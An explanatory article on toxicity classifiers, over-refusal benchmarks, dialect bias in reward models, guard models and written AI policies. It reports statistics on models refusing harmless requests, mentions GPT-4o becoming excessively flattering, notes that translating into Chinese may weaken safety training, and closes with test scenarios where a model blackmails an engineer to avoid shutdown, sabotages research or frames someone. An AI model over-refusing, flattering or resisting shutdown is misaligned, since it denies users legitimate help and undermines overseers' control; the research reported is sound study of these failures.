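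Public rankings had the same weakness. Stanford's HELM, which compared 37 language models, had scored each model when it was added. Rescoring their outputs in April 2023 changed the main toxicity figure for 13 models but the rank of 24, because when one model moves up, others move down. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the ranking was still useful for identifying them.

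Pozzobon and colleagues recommended rescoring every model's output with the same version of Perspective, and keeping a fixed set of sentences to detect when it changed. Neither will be possible after Perspective closes. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues therefore scored 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and released the scores. Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same text. But they won't have Perspective scores for a new model's output, so nobody will be able to add models to the old rankings on equal terms.

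### Would another classifier agree?

Switching classifiers may change the result completely. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran five assistant models through four safety tests and scored every answer with all four tests' classifiers. Perspective and a classifier for implicit hate checked for hostile language, while the other two checked whether the answer complied with a harmful request.

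The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which, as on Fleiss' kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting agreement for chance matters when few answers are harmful. Suppose one classifier flags 20 of 1,000 answers and another flags 100, with 10 flagged by both. They give the same verdict on 90% of the answers, but chance alone would produce 88.4%, so kappa is only 0.14.

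Gugg and colleagues compared six pairs of classifiers on four tests, and kappa was below 0.20 in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions were the two classifiers for harmful requests, which reached 0.38 on one test, and the two for hostile language, which reached 0.33 on another.

Classifiers can have low agreement and still be accurate, because they detect different harms. Polite instructions for making a weapon are dangerous but not toxic, so no single score is a general measure of safety. Perspective flagged 5.9% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's continuations of toxic prompts and the same share of Llama2-7B-Chat's. A buyer who looked only at toxicity would have considered these two old models equally safe, but on a test of harmful requests, Mistral complied with 89% and Llama 2 with 3.5%.

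The share of outputs that Perspective flagged also depended on the task. It rose from 3% to 18% when Gugg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise the toxic prompts instead of responding to them. Some of that increase may be harmless, since an accurate summary of an insult often has to mention the insult.

### What a replacement would need

Hartmann and colleagues drew up ten requirements for a successor, each based on one of Perspective's failures.

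| Requirement | What the successor should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Label every version permanently, so that researchers can repeat a measurement |
| Validity | State what it measures and where that definition stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Report its performance separately for each language |
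| Independence | Be open source, free of control by any one company, and separate from what it grades |
| Transparency | Publish its model, training data and rating instructions |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and record their disagreements |
| Accountability | Undergo continuous outside audits and publish the resulting changes |
| Sustainability | Have enough funders to survive the loss of any one |

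According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets even the first two. Detoxify is open source but inherits Jigsaw's definition. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model without changing the service's name. Guard models that take a written policy let users supply their own definition, but users rarely track versions of the policy.

The requirements also conflict in places. A tool that considers who is speaking to whom needs more personal data, and publishing details about raters could expose them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge these conflicts but don't estimate what a successor would cost. Independence alone wouldn't prevent circular testing either, because a developer can filter and grade a model with an open-source classifier just as easily as with Perspective. Researchers would also have to follow the rule that no tool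 should both label the training data and grade the resulting model.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and rating guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. Meta made a similar handover in 2022, when it stopped running Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, and passed it to the non-profit MLCommons.

They also caution against concluding that Perspective was worse than its rivals. Its faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published training data, technical papers and its own bias tests, while closed competitors have disclosed much less.

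## Do assistants refuse for the same surface reasons?

Developers teach assistants to refuse partly by training them on dangerous requests paired with refusals. Suppose 200 of the training requests contain the word "kill" and 190 of those are dangerous. A model that refused every request containing "kill" would be right on 95% of them, so training would do little to teach it that "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, is harmless. Perspective made the same kind of mistake with "gay". Assistants have made it too, although newer ones rarely do on simple examples. The evidence on dialect is more mixed.

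### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed three openly available models as they learned to refuse. The training data had 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 toxic requests with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of toxic requests, but their refusal rate for harmless requests that only sounded toxic also rose above 20%. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

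The researchers explain this by the way training works. Each example changes the model's internal settings, which also changes its answers to other requests. When the model learns to refuse a toxic request *x*, its chance of refusing another request *x*′ changes roughly in proportion to how similarly it treats them:

Δ*P*(refuse | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*).

*K* measures how much an adjustment made for one request carries over to another. Lu and colleagues estimated it for 25 toxic requests, 25 that only sounded toxic and 25 ordinary ones. Between the toxic requests and the ones that only sounded toxic, *K* stayed high throughout training. The models were learning to refuse more without getting better at telling toxic requests from harmless ones that sounded similar.

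These models were small and trained with a simple method. Commercial developers can also train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, much as Jigsaw added harmless text containing identity terms.

### XSTest and its successors

Röttger, who led the work on the HateCheck test for classifiers, took a similar approach to assistants in *XSTest* (2023). It has 250 safe prompts, along with unsafe ones that use similar words. Several leading models of the time refused many of the safe prompts, which the paper attributes to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. One version of Meta's Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful".

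Nearly all recent models pass. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models on XSTest and several newer test sets in August 2026. Of the newer sets, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject contain harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, while StrongREJECT contains harmful prompts that a model should refuse.

| Share of prompts refused | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench-Hard (safe) | FalseReject (safe) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
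|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

The table counts only refusals that the models wrote themselves. For Opus 5, a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 13.0% of FalseReject prompts. Adding those raises its refusal rates to 23.6% and 28.7%, which are no longer among the lowest. Across all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's collection, the classifier accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals.

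A model can refuse more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash refused almost as many of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but only about half as many of the harmless requests in FalseReject.

XSTest probably makes recent models look better than they are, because developers have been able to train on its prompts since 2023. The newer sets tend to make models look worse, because their designers looked for prompts that models wrongly refuse. A 27% refusal rate on FalseReject therefore doesn't mean that users see 27% of their harmless requests refused. Somebody also had to decide that each prompt was harmless, and people may disagree about the borderline ones.

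Even counting refusals is prone to surface errors, because many tests have searched for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry". This search counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers to Jordan's prompts as refusals. Two AI judges that read the full answers counted 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered. Opus 5 tended to decline in a conversational way, so the search found fewer refusals (7.0%) than the judges did (11.5%).

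Requests about fictional characters caused particular trouble in an earlier extension of XSTest. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 340 safe prompts of 12 kinds. All four answered factual questions such as what sarin gas is made of. But DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model, fully refused 64% of requests for private details about fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. Counting partial refusals, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, refused 3.9% of all the safe prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. Qwen2-VL, which specialises in images, refused 27% according to the paper's results table, but 57% according to its text.

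### Which words tip a model into refusing?

A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers that represent the text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these numbers to train a simple classifier to distinguish malicious prompts from ordinary ones in three open models. It did so accurately, but when they gave it 100 harmless prompts of the sort that models often refuse, it classified most of them as malicious.

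That fits the finding that refusals spread between similar requests. However, the classifier never had to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, so it may have learned only to detect alarming subjects. The models could still hold information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested individual words more directly. They took harmless prompts that eight open models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by no more than 2 points. Because the synonym preserved the request's meaning, this is strong evidence that the models were reacting partly to the word itself.

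To find out which words matter most, the researchers added words from matched pairs, one harmful and one neutral, such as "bomb" and "garden", to the end of 96 prompts. They measured how differently the two words in each pair changed a model's internal numbers, and averaged these differences to get a single direction associated with refusal. They then scored 71,583 words by how far each one pushed a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in that direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes pushed it towards refusal, while words for writing styles, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", pushed it away.

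Adding one of the ten strongest words to a harmless prompt raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding a neutral word did. This result is weaker evidence of a mistake than the synonym test's, because an added word for a sex crime can change what the request appears to be about. In nearly all of its refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

The ranking also varied between models, so a developer couldn't rely on a list made for someone else's model. Teaching a model to ignore such words wasn't safe either, because the synonyms also made models more likely to answer harmful prompts. The words carried some real information, as "gay" did in Wikipedia comments.

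### Refusing to clean up hate speech

A forum moderator might ask an assistant to rewrite a hateful comment without the abuse. The request is harmless despite the comment's content. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave this task to nine models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They used about 47,000 toxic English texts from three datasets, including the Davidson collection of tweets.

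Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. They were highest on HateXplain, where many texts name a social group. Mixtral refused 32.5% of those texts, Mistral 26.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 19.4%. The researchers also counted answers that rewrote the text but added moral advice as refusals, so the share of requests that got no rewritten text was lower.

For each kind of target, they divided its share of the refused texts by its share of all the texts. A ratio above 1 means the models refused texts with that kind of target more often than average.

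| Target of the hateful text | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Disability and other abilities | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

At these ratios, a model that refused 10% of texts overall would refuse about 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender or sex. A forum dealing with abuse of immigrants would get less help than one dealing with sexism.

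Swearing explained little of this, since only about a fifth of the refused HateXplain texts contained a swear word. Refused texts tended to get higher toxicity scores from a version of Detoxify. The ratios don't adjust for toxicity, so texts about nationality may have been refused more partly because they were nastier. But Detoxify may give a text a higher score just because it names a group, which makes it hard to tell whether texts were refused for being nasty or for naming a group.

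Im and colleagues reduced refusals from 11.8% to 1.1% by translating the English texts into Chinese, having the model rewrite them in Chinese, and translating the results back. If the refusals had depended on the meaning of the texts, changing the language should have made less difference. But the models' safety training may also just work less well in Chinese, in which case the same method could help people get answers to harmful requests.

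### Reward models and African American English

Reward models learn from human preferences, so they could pick up the same bias against African American English that toxicity classifiers did. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used rules to convert the requests and answers into African American English and tested the models again.

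The reward models chose the better answer less often in the dialect, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically reliable for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a user asked where to have a sick dog put down. The reward model preferred an answer that offered sympathy and suggested a vet when the answers were in mainstream English, but preferred a flat refusal when they were in the dialect.

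All 17 models also gave lower scores to answers in the dialect, even when the request was in the dialect too. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to reply in mainstream English. Some speakers may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer can't tell from accuracy scores which kind of reply people prefer.

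The converted text is a weakness of the study, because speakers of the dialect had rated the output of one of the conversion tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The researchers also tested the reward models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. This time nine models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no reliable difference. Part of the original result may therefore have come from the converted text being unnatural. However, most of the human-written texts were tweets with no request, which reward models aren't designed to score.

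*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports similarly inconsistent preferences in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to reasoning problems posed in standard English and in African American English. Eight models had a reliable preference, but the differences in score were small and depended on the subject. On average, the scores favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for problems about planning, so a developer couldn't correct them by adding a fixed bonus for text in African American English.

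Yang found a more consistent drop in answer quality. Writing the problems in African American English lowered the accuracy of nine small models by 3.1 percentage points, more than adding typing errors or translating the problems into other languages did. Larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5, also did worse in the dialect.

### What assistants infer from dialect

An assistant's response may also reflect assumptions about the writer. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard English and asked them to describe the writers. The models associated African American English with more negative traits, such as laziness, and showed the same prejudice in judgements about jobs and crime. But when the prompt explicitly mentioned African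 Americans, GPT-4 and other models trained on human feedback described them positively. The training had apparently discouraged openly racist statements without removing the negative associations with the dialect.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, ran a similar test on three later models, including DeepSeek-V3. The models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English equivalents on 12 traits. Like the earlier models, they rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate. The gap widened when they rated both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, although some other versions of Llama didn't consistently show this widening. Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that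 naming the group made models more positive.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap for some traits when a model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

A model can be prejudiced without refusing more often. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) had two open models complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Refusals rose when users said they were Black, but fell to almost zero when the instruction was in African American English. Naming an identity therefore had the same kind of effect as it once had on Perspective, but using the dialect had the opposite effect.

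The answers to the dialect prompts were also more negative about sensitive topics, so users who wrote in dialect got more answers but less protection. However, the dialect condition relied on one instruction, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The researchers drafted it with help from a language model rather than native speakers. The models may have been responding to its casual tone, and a naturally written request could have a different effect.

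### Contrasting examples and reasoning

The most direct remedy is to show a model harmful and harmless requests that look alike. Lu and colleagues added a training stage before the model learned to refuse. In this stage, they pushed the model's internal representations of 250 harmless but toxic-sounding prompts away from those of 500 toxic ones. When they taught the model to refuse toxic requests, it refused fewer harmless ones than it did without the extra stage, with little loss of safety or general ability. The 250 prompts came from XSTest, which was also one of the five tests of over-refusal, so the results on the other four are better evidence.

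A developer can also change the prompt without changing the model. Yuan, Nie and colleagues used software to identify the word that had triggered a refusal, then told the model to ignore that word or rephrased the request. Both methods led Llama models to answer more safe prompts, but they could weaken the models' protections against unsafe ones.

Developers can also train a model to reason about their policy before it answers, as OpenAI did with o3, but wording could still change whether o3 refused. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked it twice for the same technical details about setting off a material used in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Its reasoning focused on what the user seemed to intend because the policy did.

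### Rewarding safe answers

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI had the model work out how much help it could safely give, instead of deciding whether a request was acceptable.

First, they gave a model each request together with the relevant safety policy, and recorded its reasoning and answer. They trained the assistant to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy. It learned to choose between a full answer, a general answer that left out dangerous details, and a refusal that gave a reason and suggested alternatives. Next, they scored its new answers for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and trained it to maximise

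*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question is fully helpful but clearly unsafe. Its reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might be completely safe but score only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A general explanation that is safe and moderately helpful might get 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing required models to refuse requests that looked like requests for advice on committing a crime. Its new policy bases refusal on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. An assistant can now describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but it can't give step-by-step instructions. It should still refuse anyone who states a clear intention to cause harm.

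To measure the effect, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe answers, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The second model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful for harmless and ambiguous requests, and more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Some of that last gain came from the scoring method, because a bare refusal received the lowest mark while safety advice or alternatives received higher ones.

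A separate test with human reviewers is more convincing because they applied their own standards, without seeing OpenAI's policy. Three to five people compared the two models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, OpenAI ran the study on its own models.

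The new method also made failures less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the training method may explain only part of the improvement. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that trains models to explain their limits and offer safer alternatives.

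### How refusing differs from flagging

A toxicity classifier only returns a score, but an assistant can ask what the user is trying to achieve, explain its concern or answer the safe part of the question. So when it is unsure about a request, it doesn't have to choose between helping fully and not helping at all. This is why OpenAI could improve both safety and helpfulness, which a site can't do just by moving a classifier's threshold.

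An assistant also sees the conversation, whereas Perspective usually judged a comment on its own, but an assistant doesn't always use that context well. Yuan, Nie and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a debate in an ethics class or a game set in a magical world, each with 20 questions that were safe in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 answered more than 60% of the questions in full, while Qwen2-VL refused about 70%. The test was harder than a normal conversation because the models saw the scenario's description only with the first question. After that, they had to infer the scenario from up to four of their previous answers.

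A refusal can itself offend. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. The models complied at least partly with 21%. When refusing, most models usually gave an ethical reason, describing the request as wrong rather than citing a company rule. They softened refusals mainly by suggesting alternatives and rarely by showing sympathy.

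That tone may suit a malicious request, but a harmless user who gets the same response is accused of wrongdoing as well as denied help. Someone asking about self-harm may feel ashamed and stop asking. Li and colleagues cite research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating than answers that offered some safe information, so the wording of a refusal affects how much harm a false positive does.

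An assistant can also do harm without refusing, through what it writes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how three models wrote in African American English. The models used its grammatical features less than people do, and their writing retained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing. A developer who measured only refusals would miss both problems.

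## Does writing the rule down settle the dispute?

Perspective's standard came from thousands of raters' votes, and nobody could look up why a particular comment scored 0.8. Developers now more often start with a written policy and give it to a model, either during training or each time the model judges a message. People who object to a decision can then argue about a specific sentence in the policy. But they may still disagree about what the sentence means, and the model may not follow it.

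### How a guard model reads a policy

Some guard models take the policy as part of their prompt, along with the message to judge and a request for a verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, which Meta built by training a language model on about 14,000 examples sorted into six categories of harm. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category. The probability it gives to "unsafe" serves as a score, so the operator still has to choose a threshold. Google's ShieldGemma, released in 2024, works similarly but answers "yes" or "no".

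Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard with different wordings of the policy in its prompt, without retraining it. They used messages that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories and measured average precision, which is precision averaged over levels of recall. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus descriptions and a few examples. The last score was higher than the 0.856 that OpenAI's own moderation service achieved on the same messages.

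The two sets of categories covered similar harms, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would follow a policy that contradicted its training. A harder test would change one clause and check whether only the relevant verdicts changed. Oesterling and colleagues came close to this with GPT-4o, whose labels reflected whether they had told it to treat weapons or drugs as safe. But an instruction like that is much easier to apply than a rule about which insults go too far.

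In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that reason about a policy before giving a verdict. The company tested them by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. These figures understate how often the models judge an individual policy correctly. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only about 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

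OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could do better than these models, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. A company whose rule rarely changes may therefore still prefer to train a classifier on labels.

### When Meta moved the line

In January 2025, Meta changed what counted as hateful on Facebook and Instagram. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that the company was dropping restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender identity because people often debate them in politics. The revised policy allowed "allegations of mental illness or abnormality" based on gender or sexual orientation, but still banned those based on other protected traits, such as race. The new policy could therefore allow a post calling gay people mentally ill that the old one banned.

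Four years earlier, Meta had decided that attacks on LGBTQ people were among the first its software should remove. In 2025 it still banned slurs against them, but it had reversed its position on a claim that many people find just as hateful.

Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals had been mistakes. The company would keep using automated systems to look for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but would act on less severe ones only after someone reported them. It would also raise the confidence threshold its systems had to meet before removing anything.

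Early results in Meta's integrity report for the first quarter of 2025 showed that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the new wording, because Meta changed the rule, the threshold and the use of automation together. The fall in mistakes doesn't prove that the systems became more accurate either, because a company that removes half as many posts at the same error rate makes half as many mistakes.

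The new rule also changed what counts as an error. Leaving up a post that called gay people mentally ill was a false negative under the old policy, while removing it is a false positive under the new one. Both error rates could improve even if the software treated every post as before and users found the site no less hateful.

### What must change after the rule does

Suppose a company has a classifier trained on a million labelled comments and makes a change like Meta's. 30,000 of the comments mention gender or sexual orientation, and raters marked 6,000 of those as violations.

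Because the new rule is looser, only those 6,000 labels can change. If five raters judge each comment again, the company needs 30,000 new judgements. If it later tightens the rule, it will have to review the comments labelled harmless, and there are at least four times as many. The old labels usually don't include the raters' reasons, so they do little to narrow the search. After relabelling, the company must retrain the classifier, choose a new threshold and check that nothing else has changed.

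If the raters gave their own opinions instead of applying a rule, those opinions won't change when the company changes its policy. The company would have to collect new ratings under different instructions.

With a guard model that reads the policy, the company can edit one sentence and apply the new rule to the next message. It still needs people to relabel its test examples, or it will be measuring the model against the old rule, but there may be a few thousand of these rather than a million.

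| Task | Classifier trained on labels | Guard model that reads the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule | Rewrite the raters' instructions | Edit the prompt |
| Update the training data | Relabel every comment the change could affect | Usually unnecessary |
| Update the model | Retrain it | Usually unnecessary |
| Check the result | Relabel the test set and choose a new threshold | Relabel the test set and check the threshold |

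Some systems with a written policy are harder to change than this. When Anthropic rewrote the biology rules for Claude's guard models, it also had to retrain the models. Changing an assistant's own refusals often takes training too.

Policy prompts are easy to edit, but few users track their versions, so an operator can change one as quietly as Jigsaw retrained Perspective. If a site's removals double, an outsider can't tell whether users became ruder or someone deleted a line from the prompt.

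Tracking versions is a simple solution that other software projects already use. Hartmann and colleagues point to EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a free tool for testing language models. Each test has a version number. When contributors make a change that affects results, they raise the number and record the date and a description of the change. A moderation company could do the same with its policy prompt, provided it also recorded which model it used the prompt with.

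### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote

OpenAI publishes its standards for its assistants in a document called the Model Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which include "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups" and a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI let its models discuss hate speech but not write hateful content meant to demean members of a protected group or promote discrimination against them. On disputed questions, it wanted models to take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions fairly.

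OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency and acting with care. It also removed most of its rules about style, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and added principles on social norms.

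The treatment of contested speech probably changed less than the new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". OpenAI kept its hierarchy of instructions, in which only the company can change the rules at the top. Users can explicitly override lower-level principles, and context can override the weakest defaults. For offensive speech, a rule's level determines whether a user who asks for a crude joke can get one.

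The new version also covers users who may be about to do something they will regret, such as sending an angry email. The model can point out the likely consequences, but it shouldn't act as though it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Coral's warning to commenters worked similarly, except that Coral could still hold the comment for a moderator.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company says it generally prefers cultivating "good values and judgment" to imposing strict rules, and it gives reasons for most of what it asks. The constitution has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which covers weapons capable of mass casualties but not offensive speech. Claude is supposed to decide whether to write something hurtful by weighing its likely harm against its value to the user and others.

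Anthropic asks Claude to discuss politics in neutral terms, give balanced information and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents overlap more than Mowshowitz's account suggests. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October rewrite widened the difference. But OpenAI also explains its rules, and Anthropic has some absolute ones.

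A comedian's request for jokes about her own religion would show the difference. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the model's response depends on whether she wants to demean a protected group. She probably doesn't, so the model should help. If it refuses, she can quote the rule to show that the refusal was a mistake. Under Anthropic's approach, the response also depends on who will hear the jokes and what they are for. This should work better for requests that the rules' drafters didn't anticipate. But two careful readers could weigh the same considerations differently, so it would be harder for her to prove that a refusal was wrong.

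*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a further reason for preferring instructions to broad moral judgement. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because training them to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument is weaker for hateful content, because OpenAI has already made a moral judgement by choosing which groups to protect and what counts as demeaning them.

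### The words still need interpreting

People who fully accept OpenAI's rule can still disagree about whether a particular statement "demeans" someone. Suppose a student asks for the strongest case against same-sex marriage for a debate. Some of the best-known arguments claim that gay couples make worse parents. One reader will call that claim demeaning whatever the student intends, while another will see it as a normal part of the assignment.

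More detail helps, as it did when Röttger and colleagues gave raters thorough guidelines. But each added detail settles a case by choosing one of the competing answers. A rule permitting claims about gay parents in debate exercises would make models more consistent, but people who find the claims hateful would then object to the rule instead of to individual answers.

Examples can also make a rule look more precise than it is. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several principles already support, so they don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict. The five values often conflict. When a user requests a vicious satire of a religious leader, following the user's intent conflicts with avoiding harm to believers, and an example about an obviously malicious request won't help the model choose between them.

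Some posts are hard for another reason, because a model can be given a clear rule and still fail to recognise that a post breaks it. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a submission to Meta's Oversight Board by a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption was "- 6 million" followed by a juice box emoji, which some users post because "juice" sounds like "Jews". No reasonable person disputes that celebrating the Holocaust is hateful, but the model has to recognise the code to apply the rule. A policy that listed the emoji would soon be out of date and might also catch harmless posts about juice.

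### Do models apply the same text consistently?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in written standards in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly on more than 70,000 of the requests. Some of this is expected because the companies have different standards. But when OpenAI's own models disagreed on a request, their answers were also much more likely to break the company's Model Spec.

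The researchers then had three leading models judge whether answers complied with the Model Spec, and the models agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). Röttger's raters had reached 0.78 with detailed guidelines, but they were labelling ordinary tweets, whereas these requests were designed to be difficult. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often models disagree in daily use. But it shows that a developer can't just give a model the document and treat its judgment on a hard case as the correct reading.

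A model can also break a rule whose meaning is clear. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibited. The study tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents, using each developer's models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. A company's models might share its blind spots, so using them as judges probably makes compliance look better than it is.

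*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), KIberblick's German news report on the October rewrite, quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Publishing the spec at least lets outsiders measure the shortfall. The New York Times's comment data passed newspaper moderation standards on to other sites, but nobody could run the same check on those standards because the sites had never written them down as policy.

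### Training on reasons

Developers can make a model follow a document more reliably by training it on examples of good behaviour. The easiest examples to collect resemble the tests the model failed, but they may teach it only to pass those tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on such examples with teaching the reasons behind the behaviour.

The Anthropic researchers used three fictional situations in which a model could pursue its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In another, it could sabotage research, and in the third, it could frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

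They first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model had behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers by instructing the model to think carefully about ethics, be open about uncertainty, and argue against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to people. They removed the instruction before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without being told to.

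| Training data | Size (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

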